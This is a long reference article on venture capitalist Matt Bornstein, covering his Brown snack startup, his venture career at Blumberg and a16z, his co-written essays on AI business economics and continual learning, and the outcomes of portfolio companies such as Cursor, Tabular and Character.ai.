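# Matt Bornstein: career, writing and investments at Andreessen Horowitz

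## How did Matt Bornstein become a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz?

Matt Bornstein is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a California venture capital firm usually called a16z. He invests in artificial intelligence and data systems, including the coding tool Cursor, and has written several essays on how AI companies work as businesses. The firm made him a general partner on 21 January 2026, about six years after he joined. A little over twenty-one years before that promotion, he and three classmates began selling snacks online to Brown University students.

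Most of the information about his career comes from a16z itself and from short biographies in directories and on a conference website. These rarely include dates and differ in small ways.

### Venture capital, a16z and its ranks

A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and uses it to buy shares in young private companies. Most of those companies return little, so the fund depends on the few that are bought by a larger company or list on a stock exchange. Investors call either event an exit. Startups sell their shares in stages, starting with a seed round, then a Series A, a Series B and so on. In each round one firm, the lead investor, settles the price and terms with the founders and usually puts in the most money, and other firms then join. People in the industry also use "led" more loosely, for the person who handled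 a deal inside a firm, whether or not that firm led the round. Accounts of Bornstein's career use the word in both senses.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded a16z in 2009. By May 2024 it managed $42 billion, according to *Andreessen Horowitz*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. It has grown since, and in 2025 it raised more than $15 billion, over 18% of all US venture capital that year, according to Converge Digest's *a16z Details $15B Fundraise with Focus on AI, Crypto, and Infrastructure* (2026). Separate teams run its funds, some of which focus on a field and others on companies of a certain age. The growth team, which backs companies that already have customers and revenue, manages over $22 billion across five funds, as David George wrote in *Alex Immerman* (2026).

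In law, a fund's general partner is the party that manages it, while the limited partners are outside investors who supply money and do not pick the companies. Firms also use "general partner" as a job title for the senior people who do pick them. Titles below that rank are less consistent. In Sacra's *TCT Rising Star Badge*, an investor at the seed firm Boldstart, asked what a principal does, said "it depends on the firm" and added that everything from analyst to principal was much the same job. a16z also uses "partner" loosely, and its long-serving head of marketing was an "operating partner". The promotion that matters is from partner to general partner, which Connie Chan, who focused on China, received in July 2018, as Marinova reported in *VC Firm Andreessen Horowitz Promotes Connie Chan to General Partner* (2018).

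Bornstein's area at the firm is AI infrastructure, meaning the chips, cloud services, models, data systems and developer tools that other people use to build AI products. The Daily Upside's *Andreessen Horowitz Stakes $3B on Bursting the AI Bubble Bet* quotes the firm's own list, which covers foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses), core AI systems, developer tools, and new kinds of cloud, data and security systems. The firm has stayed out of data centre construction, where The Daily Upside put spending at more than $61 billion in 2025. The infrastructure team therefore mostly buys shares in companies whose customers are programmers and engineers.

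### Brown and DormSnacks

Bornstein studied mathematics at Brown, in the class of 2007. In the autumn of 2004, as a sophomore, he launched DormSnacks.com with three classmates, Kevin Dickson, Robby Klaber and Chris Bennett. The site took orders for about 500 food and dormitory items, which the founders delivered on campus. The idea came from Dickson, who told The Brown Daily Herald that he was tired of overpriced convenience stores and of hauling groceries home in the cold (*Student enterprise DormSnacks.com opens after meeting U.'s requirements*).

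Much of the early work was dealing with the university's rules. Brown worried that businesses operating on its premises could endanger its tax-exempt status. That term it had already stopped members of a residence called Tech House from selling Ethernet cables because they had not registered with Brown Student Agencies. Dickson and the others therefore met administrators before they opened. Student enterprises could not use the campus network, so the founders ran the website outside it. Students acting as "commercial agents" also could not do business inside residence halls, so the founders asked customers to come down and collect their orders at the door.

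Dickson estimated that the founders had put several hundred hours into the company by the time it had been open four weeks. The Brown Daily Herald quoted Dickson and Klaber at length but didn't quote Bornstein or describe his part in the work. According to later sources, Bornstein was the chief technology officer (CTO), the person responsible for building and running the software.

DormSnacks lasted at least into its second year. In February 2006 another Brown student, who was starting a restaurant delivery service called Brownsnacks.com, told The Brown Daily Herald that he did not regard DormSnacks as competition, because it delivered snacks in bulk once a week and he would deliver single meals. DormSnacks also had a franchise at the University of Denver, which five sophomores opened in two residence halls on 28 October. It had taken only a handful of orders by the middle of November. University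 of Denver Magazine blamed the format, which required customers to buy in bulk (36 double rolls of toilet paper, 4.1 pounds of Goldfish crackers), and the odd range, which included whitening strips but no toothpaste. One of the five was hoping for sales of more than $1,000 a week.

His second company is much more obscure. Two investor directories, NFX's *Investing Profile* and Draftboard's *Matt Bornstein*, call it Smarter Feedback and name him as its founder. Such directories can be unreliable. NFX also lists him as a founder of the University of Washington's Applied Physics Laboratory, which dates from the Second World War, and marks every job he has held as current. Smarter Feedback is more believable because it fits what Bornstein's employers have published. When he was at Blumberg Capital, his biography on the site of the startup conference SVOD credited him with two technology companies,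 one in enterprise software and one in "tech-enabled services" (SVOD's *Matt Bornstein*). The snack delivery company must be the one in services, so Smarter Feedback would be the one in enterprise software.

The SVOD account says he "founded" both companies. His current a16z biography is more modest, saying he co-founded two "(very small) bootstrapped startups", meaning startups without outside investors. The student paper confirms that he was a co-founder of DormSnacks, at least.

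### Consulting, LinkedIn and the first venture jobs

After Brown, Bornstein worked as a strategy consultant at the Monitor Group, which Deloitte bought in 2013, took an MBA at Harvard Business School, and had a job at LinkedIn. None of his biographies gives dates for these, so their order is hard to establish. SVOD lists his work at LinkedIn as "new product development", while a16z puts him on the "biz ops" (business operations) team, which usually means internal analysis of how a company runs. He may well have done both.

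SVOD is also the only source for his first two venture firms, Greycroft Partners and Correlation Ventures. Greycroft invested in digital media. Correlation, a "quantitative" firm, relies on statistical analysis of past deals to choose new ones, which would suit a mathematics graduate. It is unclear how long he stayed at either firm or in what role, and his later biographies omit both firms.

Bornstein's official biography continued to include his job as a principal at Blumberg Capital, a San Francisco firm that invests at the seed stage. The SVOD biography credits him with more than ten years of work with startups "as both a founder and a venture capitalist". If that count starts with DormSnacks, he was at Blumberg in late 2014 or later. He was a board member or non-voting observer at four of its companies: Midfin Systems, Pachyderm, Saucey and SigOpt. An older a16z biography, preserved in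 KANDO's *Mr Matt Bornstein*, adds a fifth company, SmithRx, and states that he led Blumberg's investments in Pachyderm, SigOpt and SmithRx.

Two of the five made tools for people who build machine learning systems, and large hardware companies bought both. SigOpt sold software that searches for the best settings for an AI model. Intel announced in October 2020 that it would buy the company and use its technology across its AI hardware, but did not disclose the terms, according to Wiggers's *Intel acquires AI software optimization platform SigOpt* (2020). Pachyderm automated the steps that prepare and track data for machine learning, so that engineers could reproduce a result and see where it came from. Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought it in January 2023 to add to its supercomputing and AI products, and in *Hewlett Packard Enterprise acquires Pachyderm to expand AI-at-scale capabilities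 with reproducible AI* (2023) it named the defence contractor Lockheed Martin as a user of the combined system. That price was not disclosed either, according to Blumberg Capital's *HPE Acquires Pachyderm As Looks to Bolster its AI Dev Offerings* (2023). Without the prices, it is impossible to tell whether Blumberg did well out of either sale.

SmithRx has gone furthest as an independent company. It is a pharmacy benefit manager, a middleman that runs prescription drug plans for employers, and it markets itself as cheaper and more open than the incumbents. Founders Fund led its $9 million Series A in January 2018 and Blumberg took part, as Mack reported in *SmithRx Raises $9 Million for Bespoke Drug Benefits Platform* (2018). So either Blumberg had led an earlier round, or Bornstein "led" in the looser sense of handling the deal for his firm. SmithRx later raised $20 million in 2022 and $60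 million in a Series C led by the healthcare investor Venrock, and it was still publishing customer results on its website in the spring of 2026.

The other two were further from AI. Midfin Systems, of Redmond, Washington, helped companies combine their own computers with rented cloud capacity. CNBC put it on the first edition of a list of promising startups on the same day that an outage at Amazon's cloud service showed the risk of relying on one provider, and Wheelwright built *Hybrid cloud startup Midfin Systems gets CNBC honor* around that coincidence. Midfin's later history is hard to trace. Saucey, in Los Angeles, delivers alcohol and is the only company on the list that resembles DormSnacks. It raised a $5.4 million Series A from Bullpen Capital, with Blumberg also investing. Loizos, in *On-demand alcohol-delivery startup Saucey raises $5.4 million more*, described its market as dizzyingly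 crowded. Saucey outlasted Drizly, one of the biggest companies in that market. Saucey's *What Happened to Drizly?* describes Uber's decision to close Drizly in March 2024, three years after buying it for $1.1 billion.

This portfolio was broad but leaned toward machine learning. Bornstein backed machine learning tools some years before most investors cared about them, along with companies in drug plans and beer delivery.

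### Arrival at a16z

Andreessen Horowitz has not published a start date for Bornstein. Martin Casado, who heads the infrastructure practice and announced Bornstein's promotion, wrote in *Matt Bornstein* (2026) that Bornstein had joined "over 6 years ago", which means before 21 January 2020. This fits with his first known essay for a16z, which came out the following month. He was probably still at Blumberg in January 2018, because he handled SmithRx there and Blumberg was buying SmithRx shares that month. The best guess is that he joined in the second half of 2019, since people seldom write "over six years" when they mean seven.

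Bornstein's firm at the time and a16z had both invested in SigOpt, a16z as a seed investor. In *SigOpt*, Casado (2016) described asking to meet the founders after hearing colleagues praise the company. He was struck that such a young business had customers in fields as far apart as high-frequency trading and beer brewing. Casado later recalled that he and his colleagues would run into Bornstein "in every important deal". Outsiders can't check that compliment, which comes from a congratulatory post, but SigOpt is one deal where the two firms did overlap.

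Bornstein joined Andreessen Horowitz below the rank of partner. An early biography, *Matt Bornstein* in a16z's former online magazine Future, lists him as a principal focused on companies that sell to businesses. The KANDO text describes him as a partner on the "enterprise deal team". It is unclear when he was promoted to partner, because firms overwrite biographies and seldom date them. He was still a partner in 2023 or later, since Draftboard lists him with that title and an investment in Mistral AI, a French AI model company founded in 2023.

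His move from enterprise to infrastructure seems to reflect a change in the firm's structure more than in his work. Casado's 2016 post on SigOpt is filed under "Enterprise" on the firm's website, and Casado's post on Bornstein ten years later is filed under "Infra", though both concern the same sort of company. In 2024, a16z raised a $1.25 billion fund for AI infrastructure. This was apparently the team's first fund of its own, because the announcement of another team member's promotion, Jennifer Li's, linked it to raising "our first infrastructure fund". Bornstein had been working on AI and data systems since before the team was called infrastructure.

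### The promotion of January 2026

Casado gave several reasons for making Bornstein a general partner. When Bornstein arrived, AI was a niche that was "almost working", and Casado considered his understanding of its market and technology unique among venture investors. He also credited Bornstein with helping to build the team and its AI portfolio, and singled out two investments Bornstein had led, Cursor and the data company Tabular. Tabular had been sold to Databricks at what Casado called an outsized profit for investors. Casado also cited Bornstein's help in shaping how the team decides on investments, and his essays, which Casado ranked among the most read in the firm's history.

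All of this comes from a close colleague and co-author writing on the firm's own site. Whether Bornstein was singular in 2019 is a matter of opinion. Outsiders can more easily judge the investments, especially Cursor, which SpaceX bought later in 2026. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* estimated that this deal and the sale of OpenRouter, another of the team's companies, were together worth more than $8 billion to a16z. Bornstein was promoted before the Cursor sale, so the promotion cannot have been a reward for it.

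a16z's new funds probably played a part as well. The firm promoted Bornstein and Alex Immerman, a growth investor who had been there seven years, to general partner on the same day, within weeks of the news that it had raised more than $15 billion. Of that, $6.75 billion was for the growth team and $1.7 billion for the infrastructure team. Li's promotion had also coincided with a new fund. A team with a second large fund needs more people with the authority to invest it, though Casado did not link Bornstein's promotion to the fund.

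Together with the $1.25 billion from 2024, the new fund brought the team's total to almost $3 billion, and Bornstein joined the people in charge of it when prices were very high. Casado admitted to Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by The Daily Upside, that "private valuations are crazy", but he was not worried about a bubble because he thought the users and the demand were real. Others were worried, including the economist Dean Baker, who was moving his own savings out of reach of an AI crash, and the investor Michael Burry, who foresaw the American housing collapse of 2008 and was comparing OpenAI to Netscape. The firm kept raising money anyway. At the end of August 2026, George and Raghuram announced in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* that the growth fund was being enlarged, and Casado was one of five general partners who signed the announcement of another new vehicle, the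 Machine Age Fund.

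## What has he written with Martin Casado, Guido Appenzeller and others?

Casado had written at least four essays with Bornstein by the time he announced Bornstein's promotion. a16z calls Casado a pioneer of software-defined networking in its notes to *The Great Data Debate* (2020), a podcast with Casado, Bob Muglia and others. Software-defined networking lets engineers run a computer network from central software instead of setting up each device separately. Guido Appenzeller, another co-author, invests in AI, infrastructure, open source technology and chips, according to a16z.

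Bornstein wrote three essays with Casado in 2020, several pieces on generative AI in 2023, and another long essay in 2026. All appeared on a16z's website. Many of their figures come from private conversations with founders and engineers, which outsiders cannot check. The firm also invests in the kinds of companies the essays discuss.

### The New Business of AI

In *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)*, posted on 16 February, Casado and Bornstein (2020) doubted that AI startups would make money the way software companies do, although many investors expected them to at the time. They compared businesses by gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product. Software companies typically keep 60-80% of revenue or more, because they write a program once and sell it many times. Services firms, such as consultancies, keep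 30-50% because they have to staff every project. The AI companies Casado and Bornstein knew often kept 50-60%.

Suppose an AI company takes in $100. On Casado and Bornstein's figures, it often spends $25 or more on cloud computing (rented servers) and may spend as much as $10 to $15 on cleaning and labelling data (marking what each image or sentence contains so that a model can learn from it). That comes to $35 to $40. A gross margin of 50-60% implies total direct costs of $40 to $50, which leaves up to $15 for customer support and for the people who step in when the model fails. A comparable software company has total direct costs of $20 to $40. This is only a rough budget, because the figures do not describe a single company and some startups book labelling as research. Casado and Bornstein warned founders against letting variable costs "hide in R&D".

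The software margins in the comparison came from public companies, while the AI margins came from interviews with several startup founders. Young companies often have worse margins than established ones whatever they sell, so some of the gap may be due to the companies' age.

Casado and Bornstein had a reason to think the gap would last. Every input to an AI product has to be handled by either a model, which uses computing power, or a person, who is usually more expensive. Cutting one cost therefore tends to raise the other. Some startups with especially hard tasks had found people cheaper than running a trained model. Casado and Bornstein expected the need for people to decline as models improved, but not to disappear, partly because safety, fairness and trust "demand meaningful human oversight". They thought regulators in the US and Europe were likely to require this oversight, and that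 founders should plan for its cost.

Growth was also harder than it looked, because users can type or upload almost anything, and rare cases could account for 40-50% of what a product was meant to do. Two car manufacturers might both want to detect defects but need different training data because their cameras sat in different places on the assembly line. A startup could sign five or ten good customers and decide it had a working product, but its engineers could then fall behind on each new installation.

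The technology also didn't offer much of a moat, the investors' word for whatever stops competitors from taking a company's customers, because researchers published new model designs openly and the data often belonged to the customers. Casado and Bornstein advised founders to share one model among many customers, choose narrow tasks and accept some service work. For example, a founder might do better running a translation service than selling translation software.

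### Was the problem temporary?

A month later Forbes published a reply, Determined AI's *What Andreessen Horowitz Got Wrong About AI*. Determined AI agreed with the description of AI companies in 2020 but called the forecast shortsighted. It compared AI companies to Salesforce, which spent heavily on servers and databases at first. In 2001 Tom Siebel, whose rival company was worth $30 billion, predicted that Salesforce would last less than a year. Four years later Oracle bought Siebel's company for under $6 billion. By then, cheaper computing had helped Salesforce grow. Determined AI expected competition in chips and better development software to improve AI companies' margins in a similar way.

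Determined AI sold software for training AI models, so it was predicting demand for its own product. Its analogy is also incomplete, because cheaper computing reduces the cost of handling each unusual request but doesn't make customers' requests more alike. Salesforce, by contrast, could sell much the same database program to everyone. Casado and Bornstein had already allowed for better tools, which they expected to reduce costs "by some constant" without removing them.

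They examined the causes further in *Taming the Tail* (Casado and Bornstein, 2020), posted on 12 August. In a "long-tailed" set of inputs, a randomly picked example is more likely than not to be rare. Models learn the common cases well but do poorly on the rest, and developers may need ten times as much data to make a product seem twice as good. A company can become less efficient as it grows, because each improvement costs more and helps fewer customers than the last.

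The remedies came from working engineers. Some problems don't need machine learning. For others, a team can break up the task. Cloudflare, which protects websites, sorted hundreds of types of automated visitor into six or seven groups and trained a model for each, with margins close to those of ordinary software. A marketing startup instead merged thousands of customer-specific models into one. Casado and Bornstein still thought AI would probably never quite match software. They also noted that large pre-trained language models such as GPT-3 might reduce the work per customer, though few companies used them heavily yet.

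Three years later such models were the basis of the industry, and Casado changed his view of the economics in an article he wrote with Wang, without Bornstein. In *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, published on 3 August, Casado and Wang (2023) argued that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, avoids much of the old trouble. There is often no single correct picture or story, and programmers who use an AI coding tool correct its mistakes themselves, so the vendor doesn't have to pay anyone to do it. These products also compete with expensive professionals. Casado and Wang put the computing cost of an image at a tenth of a cent, 100,000 times less than the $100 or more they estimated a designer would charge.

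That ratio compares a company's raw cost with the price a person charges, and it leaves out training, staff and discarded attempts. It is better evidence of demand than of profit, since rivals with similar models can offer the same saving and push the price down. Casado and Wang accepted that the technology itself offered no obvious defence against rivals. They thought demand would be strong enough for companies to build ordinary defences, such as brand and scale.

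### Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?

Bornstein had taken up the question of defence seven months earlier. Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado (2023), in *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?*, posted on 19 January, tried to work out which companies would keep the money that customers were starting to spend. They divided the market into three layers:

- applications, the products that people use
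- models, which companies either rent out or release for anyone to run
- infrastructure, meaning cloud services and the chips inside them

Infrastructure companies were winning. The authors estimated that application companies spent 20-40% of revenue on inference (running a model to get an answer) and on fine-tuning models for particular customers. They could pay a cloud provider directly or pay a model company, which passed on about half of its revenue to the cloud. If an application company earned $100 and paid a model company $20 to $40, a cloud provider would receive $10 to $20, which is how the authors estimated that clouds received 10-20% of revenue in generative AI.

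On these assumptions the estimate is low, because it applies only if all the money goes through model companies. If half of it went straight to cloud providers, they would receive $15 to $30 of the $100. Startups training their own models were also spending up to 80-90% of their early venture rounds on computing. Much of the money then went to Nvidia, which had reported $3.8 billion of data centre chip revenue in a single quarter.

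Applications were growing quickly, and image generation, copywriting and coding had each passed $100 million in annualised revenue. But they struggled to keep users. A few had gross margins as high as 90%, but 50-60% was more common, the same range Casado and Bornstein had given in 2020. Inference was now the main cost.

The essay's best-known claim is that generative AI had no "systemic moats", meaning that no layer of the industry was structured in a way that protected its companies from competition. Applications relied on similar models, which had similar designs and similar training data, largely from the internet. Cloud companies rented out the same Nvidia chips, and the chip designers used the same factories. Companies could still have ordinary advantages, such as more money, better access to chips or a larger sales force, but Bornstein and his co-authors did not expect these to last.

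They were less consistent about Nvidia. Elsewhere in the essay they credited it with "strong moats" built over decades through its chip designs, software and popularity with researchers. Nvidia had kept that lead even though it shared a factory with competitors.

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj extend this objection to the whole market. The three economists agree that secrecy and patents will not keep competitors out for long. They argue that companies will instead keep competitors out by controlling what surrounds a model, including computing capacity, private data and what they learn from users. Google and Amazon built their positions on technology that their competitors understood. The economists therefore expect a few large companies to dominate foundation models, leaving newcomers to build applications. Their account better explains how technology companies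 have kept their customers in the past. A market is easy to enter when every company can use the same technology, but one company can still pull ahead later.

Bornstein and Appenzeller returned to the subject on 17 May 2024 in a podcast with Derrick Harris, where they refined the 2023 essay's argument (*Open Models and Maturation*, Appenzeller, Bornstein and Harris, 2024). The essay had left open whether users were abandoning AI products because the products were weak or because the market was new. Bornstein now described growth as a "sawtooth" that jumped when a company released something impressive and flattened until the next release, so a quiet month was poor evidence that the boom had ended. Appenzeller dismissed the idea that licensed data could be a moat. Models process text as word fragments called tokens, and developers wanted to train on 50 trillion of them. A book holds only a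 fraction of a million, so a developer would need to license more than a million books to get one trillion.

Events in 2025 and 2026 only partly test the two essays. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a coding application, suggests that the 2023 essay was too pessimistic about applications, but a sale price reflects what the buyer expects to earn and is weak evidence of current profit. The heavy spending on data centres fits the claim that a great deal of money goes into infrastructure, but it doesn't show who will earn a return on it.

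Margins are harder to judge because private startups rarely publish them. Bornstein's later work gives some reason to think that variable costs still matter. Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026), in *Why We Need Continual Learning*, describe a shift towards agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps and carry the results of each into the next. This takes more computing per task than answering one question. The 2020 essay still seems right that each use of AI costs money, but neither sale prices nor construction budgets can confirm its 50-60% margin figure.

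### Guides for engineers

Other essays were more like manuals. On 15 October 2020, Bornstein, Casado and Jennifer Li published *Emerging Architectures for Modern Data Infrastructure*, a guide to the systems that companies use to store, move and analyse data. They asked more than 20 practitioners which systems these people used and which they would choose if they started again. They combined the answers into one large diagram, then drew three simpler plans for business reporting, for companies with many kinds of data, and for machine learning.

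The guide also covered whether data warehouses, which hold structured tables for analysts, and data lakes, which hold raw data for engineers, were merging as each acquired features of the other. It described the disagreement among experts without settling it. Bornstein, Li and Casado later published an updated version of *Emerging Architectures for Modern Data Infrastructure*. When Bornstein and Li discussed it on a podcast, dbt Labs' *Making Sense of the Last 2 years in Data*, the hosts introduced their diagram as "arguably the most nuanced" in its field.

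It is less certain whether Bornstein helped write two a16z pieces from the spring of 2023. One, on the cost of AI computing, refers to the January essay as "our previous post", which suggests that the two share some authors. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company discussed in this piece, carried it on 27 April as *Navigating the High Cost of AI Compute* (CoreWeave, 2023).

The essay gives a rule for estimating how much computation a language model needs. If a model has p parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and it reads n tokens and writes n tokens, one answer takes about 2 × n × p calculations. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and n = 1,024, that is roughly 350 trillion calculations, or about a second on a leading Nvidia chip under ideal conditions. a16z put the raw computing cost at $0.0002 to $0.0014 per thousand tokens, while OpenAI charged $0.002. That would leave 30-90%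 of the price before paying for idle chips, staff and other expenses. Training GPT-3 once would cost about $560,000 by the same method, though other estimates reached $4.6 million. The essay left open whether such costs would keep newcomers out.

The other piece, a16z's *AI Canon*, is a reading list dated 25 May 2023. It ranges from introductory articles to research papers, with sections on building products and on the AI market. It ends with thanks to Casado and several colleagues but not to Bornstein or Appenzeller, as one would expect if those two helped write it.

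*Emerging Architectures for LLM Applications* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023), which Bornstein and his colleague Rajko Radovanovic posted on 20 June, explains how to build a product on a large language model (LLM) without retraining it. To build a chatbot that answers questions about legal documents, for example, the developer splits the documents into pieces, converts each piece into numbers that represent its meaning, and stores those in a database. When a user asks a question, the program finds the most relevant pieces and sends them to the model along with the question. At the time, the largest version of GPT-4 could process only about 50 pages at once, so it mattered which pages the program chose. Bornstein and Radovanovic liked this method because it turned an AI problem into a data problem, which many companies already knew how to solve.

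In 2023 they wrote that agents "don't really work yet". By 2026 Bornstein was writing about agents that programmed for hours on their own.

Guides like these can steer customers towards particular suppliers. The blogger fzliu (2023) dismissed a16z's as "glorified marketing for portfolio companies" and recommended other surveys of the field. There is a real conflict of interest, since Replicate, which Bornstein backed, appears in both the January and June essays as a place to run open models. But the June guide also lists several competing suppliers for most jobs and names OpenAI as the usual starting point for developers.

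### Open models and grants

Anyone may download and run an open model's trained parameters. In January 2023, Bornstein and his co-authors treated open models mainly as a commercial threat to companies like OpenAI, because a hosting company could offer them without paying to train them. By June, Bornstein and Radovanovic were writing about "when (not if)" open language models would match GPT-3.5, and they expected a burst of experiments to follow.

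On 30 August 2023 Bornstein and Radovanovic announced grants for people who work on open source AI. In *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) they called a thriving open source community "essential" to AI's future and argued that its projects gave people a fuller understanding of the technology. Many developers could not afford the computing they needed. a16z would give them money without taking shares, so that the developers would not have to earn a return.

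The work they praised included making models run on weaker computers, studying security problems and "removing censorship from LLM outputs". They did not discuss how people might misuse an open model or one with its restrictions removed. Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, saw the programme as part of a wider dispute between people who think AI is safer under central control and people who want to spread models and tools widely. He put a16z in the second group and predicted that the grants would help it appear as a friend of the "little guy". The firm also had a commercial interest in open models, since it invested in companies that build or host them.

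The second round of grants, on 13 December 2023, went mainly to tools for training, running and testing language models and to visual AI projects (*Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants*, Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023). The third, on 26 June 2025, shifted towards testing what the leading models could do. Its recipients included SWE-Bench, a test built from real programming problems, and ARC Prize, a reasoning contest (*Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025).

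### Why We Need Continual Learning

Bornstein's essay of 22 April 2026, written with Malika Aubakirova, is more about research than business. It discusses how most language models stop learning when their developers release them. A product can give a model notes, past conversations and documents to read, but the model's parameters stay the same. Aubakirova and Bornstein compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and tattoos. Aubakirova, a partner on a16z's AI infrastructure team, also made the essay's case in the firm's podcast *Why We Need Continual Learning*.

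They begin by conceding that notes work well. Cursor's engineers, for example, found that instructions mattered more for their coding agents than the choice of model. But agents often fail after 20 to 100 steps, when the material they carry forward fills the available space and they lose track of the task. AI companies are trying to get agents to work for about 20,000 steps.

The main argument is about compression, so more space would not answer it. In training, a model cannot store everything it reads, so it has to find patterns that let it handle cases it has never seen. Storage of any size only keeps what is put in it. Some knowledge is also hard to write down, such as the visual texture that separates a tumour from a harmless mark on a medical scan. Aubakirova and Bornstein conclude that models may need to keep changing their parameters after release.

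The filing cabinet comparison is slightly unfair, because many agents already summarise their work as they go, which is a form of compression. Aubakirova and Bornstein acknowledge this but suspect that models would compress better if they learned how for themselves. They are more cautious about original discoveries, such as new mathematics, and leave open whether these require learning after release or only larger versions of existing models.

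They sort the methods by where the compression happens. Developers can leave the model unchanged and improve the notes it uses, attach a small module trained on a particular subject, or update the model itself. In some tasks, a module lets a model with 8 billion parameters match one with 109 billion. Updating the model is the most ambitious and least reliable choice. New training can erase old skills, a corrected fact may not carry over to the conclusions that depend on it, and developers have no dependable way to make a model forget something false. Aubakirova and Bornstein expect future systems to combine all three methods, and they describe the startups working on each, a field in which a16z could invest.

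They also say that updating a model during use would make it harder for people to control. They call the separation between training and use "a safety, auditability, and governance boundary". Developers can test a fixed model before release and know that customers are using the version they tested. If the model keeps learning, the test results go out of date. Even harmless-looking training on a narrow subject can cause bad behaviour on other subjects, attackers can teach the model false lessons over time, and private conversations can end up in its parameters, where they are hard to find and remove.

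Aubakirova and Bornstein call these "open problems, not fundamental impossibilities" and want researchers to work on them alongside the learning methods. They do not say which problems developers should solve before releasing a model that keeps learning.

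## Which companies has he backed, and what became of them?

Casado named eight companies when he announced Bornstein's promotion. He said Bornstein was the lead on two of them, Tabular and Cursor, and had "led or been involved" in the other six, which could mean anything from running the deal to advising a colleague who did.

| Company | What it does | Bornstein's role, according to Casado | Buyer, if a16z names one |
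|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Manages very large data tables in an open format | Led | Databricks |
| Cursor | Makes an editor and AI agents for programmers | Led | SpaceX |
| Mistral | Trains AI models, many of them open | Led or involved | |
| Hex | Gives data analysts a shared workspace | Led or involved | |
| Tecton | Feeds up-to-date data to machine learning models | Led or involved | Databricks |
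| Coactive | Makes images and video searchable | Led or involved | |
| Replicate | Runs open models for programmers over the internet | Led or involved | Cloudflare |
| Unconventional AI | Designs energy-saving computers for AI | Led or involved | |

### The sales to Databricks and Cloudflare

Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing data, announced in June 2024 that it would buy Tabular. It did not publish a price, but news reports put it above $1 billion. Tabular's founders had created Iceberg, a free format that lets different programs read the same large tables, while Databricks promoted a rival format. Databricks also bought Tecton in August 2025, again without publishing a price.

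Ben Horowitz sits on Databricks' board, as Newcomer's *The Week In Short* noted, so a16z had an interest in the buyer as well as the seller. That makes the price Databricks paid for Tabular slightly weaker evidence of Bornstein's judgment than the same price from an unconnected company, although Databricks had other shareholders who had no reason to overpay. The Justice Department is investigating a16z over Horowitz's seat on the Databricks board and Casado's seat on the board of Fivetran, a competitor. Newcomer's account of the investigation does not mention Tabular, Tecton or Bornstein.

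Cloudflare announced in November 2025 that it was buying Replicate, also without disclosing a price. Tabular's is the only one of these three sales with public evidence of a large profit.

### Character.ai

The a16z biography of Bornstein lists a ninth company, Character.ai, among his past investments and wrongly describes it as "acquired by Google". Character.ai runs chatbots that play characters, which many people use as companions. In August 2024 Google hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with some of its staff, and paid for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. News reports put the payment at about $2.7 billion, part of which bought out Character.ai's investors. For a16z the result resembled a sale, which may explain the biography's wording. *Investing in Inferact* (Bornstein, Cui and Raghuram, 2026) listed Character.ai and Google as separate users of the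 same software almost a year and a half after the deal.

The investment has also drawn criticism. A Florida mother sued Character.ai in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, Johnston (2026) surveyed 18 of the firm's "most notorious" investments for The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. His list includes companion apps "linked to suicide and disturbing behavior toward children". He argued that a16z was spending tens of millions of dollars to shape AI policy while companies like these profited from weak rules. Johnston chose the worst cases he could find, so his survey is weak evidence about the firm's typical investment, but his charge about companion apps doesn't depend on their being typical.

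a16z did not respond to Johnston's request for comment. Character.ai did change its product, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

Only the line in the biography links Bornstein to Character.ai, and it does not give his role. Casado left the company out of his list. There is no public evidence that Bornstein decided to invest or influenced how the chatbots interacted with children.

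### Cursor before the sale

Cursor, whose legal name is Anysphere, has four founders from MIT: Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Aman Sanger and Arvid Lunnemark. Wang, Bornstein and Casado (2026) write in *Cursor + SpaceXAI* that the founders first tried to build an email program and a design tool for mechanical engineers. They turned to programming tools because they wanted a better one for themselves. Truell's post presenting Cursor on the forum Hacker News in early 2023 drew 11 comments.

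At a16z's office in June 2024, Truell argued that large companies would buy Cursor instead of staying with VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor. The three investors later said they had found this "so hard to believe". The firm led Cursor's Series A anyway, at a valuation of $400 million, and announced it on 22 August.

Bornstein, Mascorro and colleagues (2024) gave the reasons in a post that day, *Investing in Cursor*. AI models could already do basic programming tasks, but programmers spend most of their time maintaining and correcting existing code, which requires understanding what a system is meant to do. Bornstein and his colleagues therefore thought the difficult problem was getting a model to work well alongside a person. They expected the program where the two work together to become one of the most important tools in software. Cursor was a modified VS Code, so programmers could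 keep their add-ons. It predicted their next edit, answered questions about their code and worked with all the latest models. The post names several companies whose staff used it, including Replicate, which was also an a16z investment.

Soon afterwards a16z and Thrive Capital led Cursor's next round, at a $2.5 billion valuation. By November 2025 investors valued the company at $29.3 billion, Fortune (2026) reported, and its annualised revenue had reached $1 billion in under two years.

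Cursor was vulnerable because it resold access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which then launched their own coding products. Anthropic released Claude Code in the spring of 2025. Late that year, models became good enough for programmers to hand over whole tasks, so the editor mattered less. Newcomer's *Cursor Investors Set for Epic Payout from Musk's Juggernaut* recounted that critics also complained about Cursor's costs and changing prices.

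Cursor released its own coding model, Composer, in October 2025. On 5 January 2026, Truell told staff they had to match the world's best coding models. Composer 1.5 followed in February and Composer 2 five weeks later. Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Composer 2.5 came out in May.

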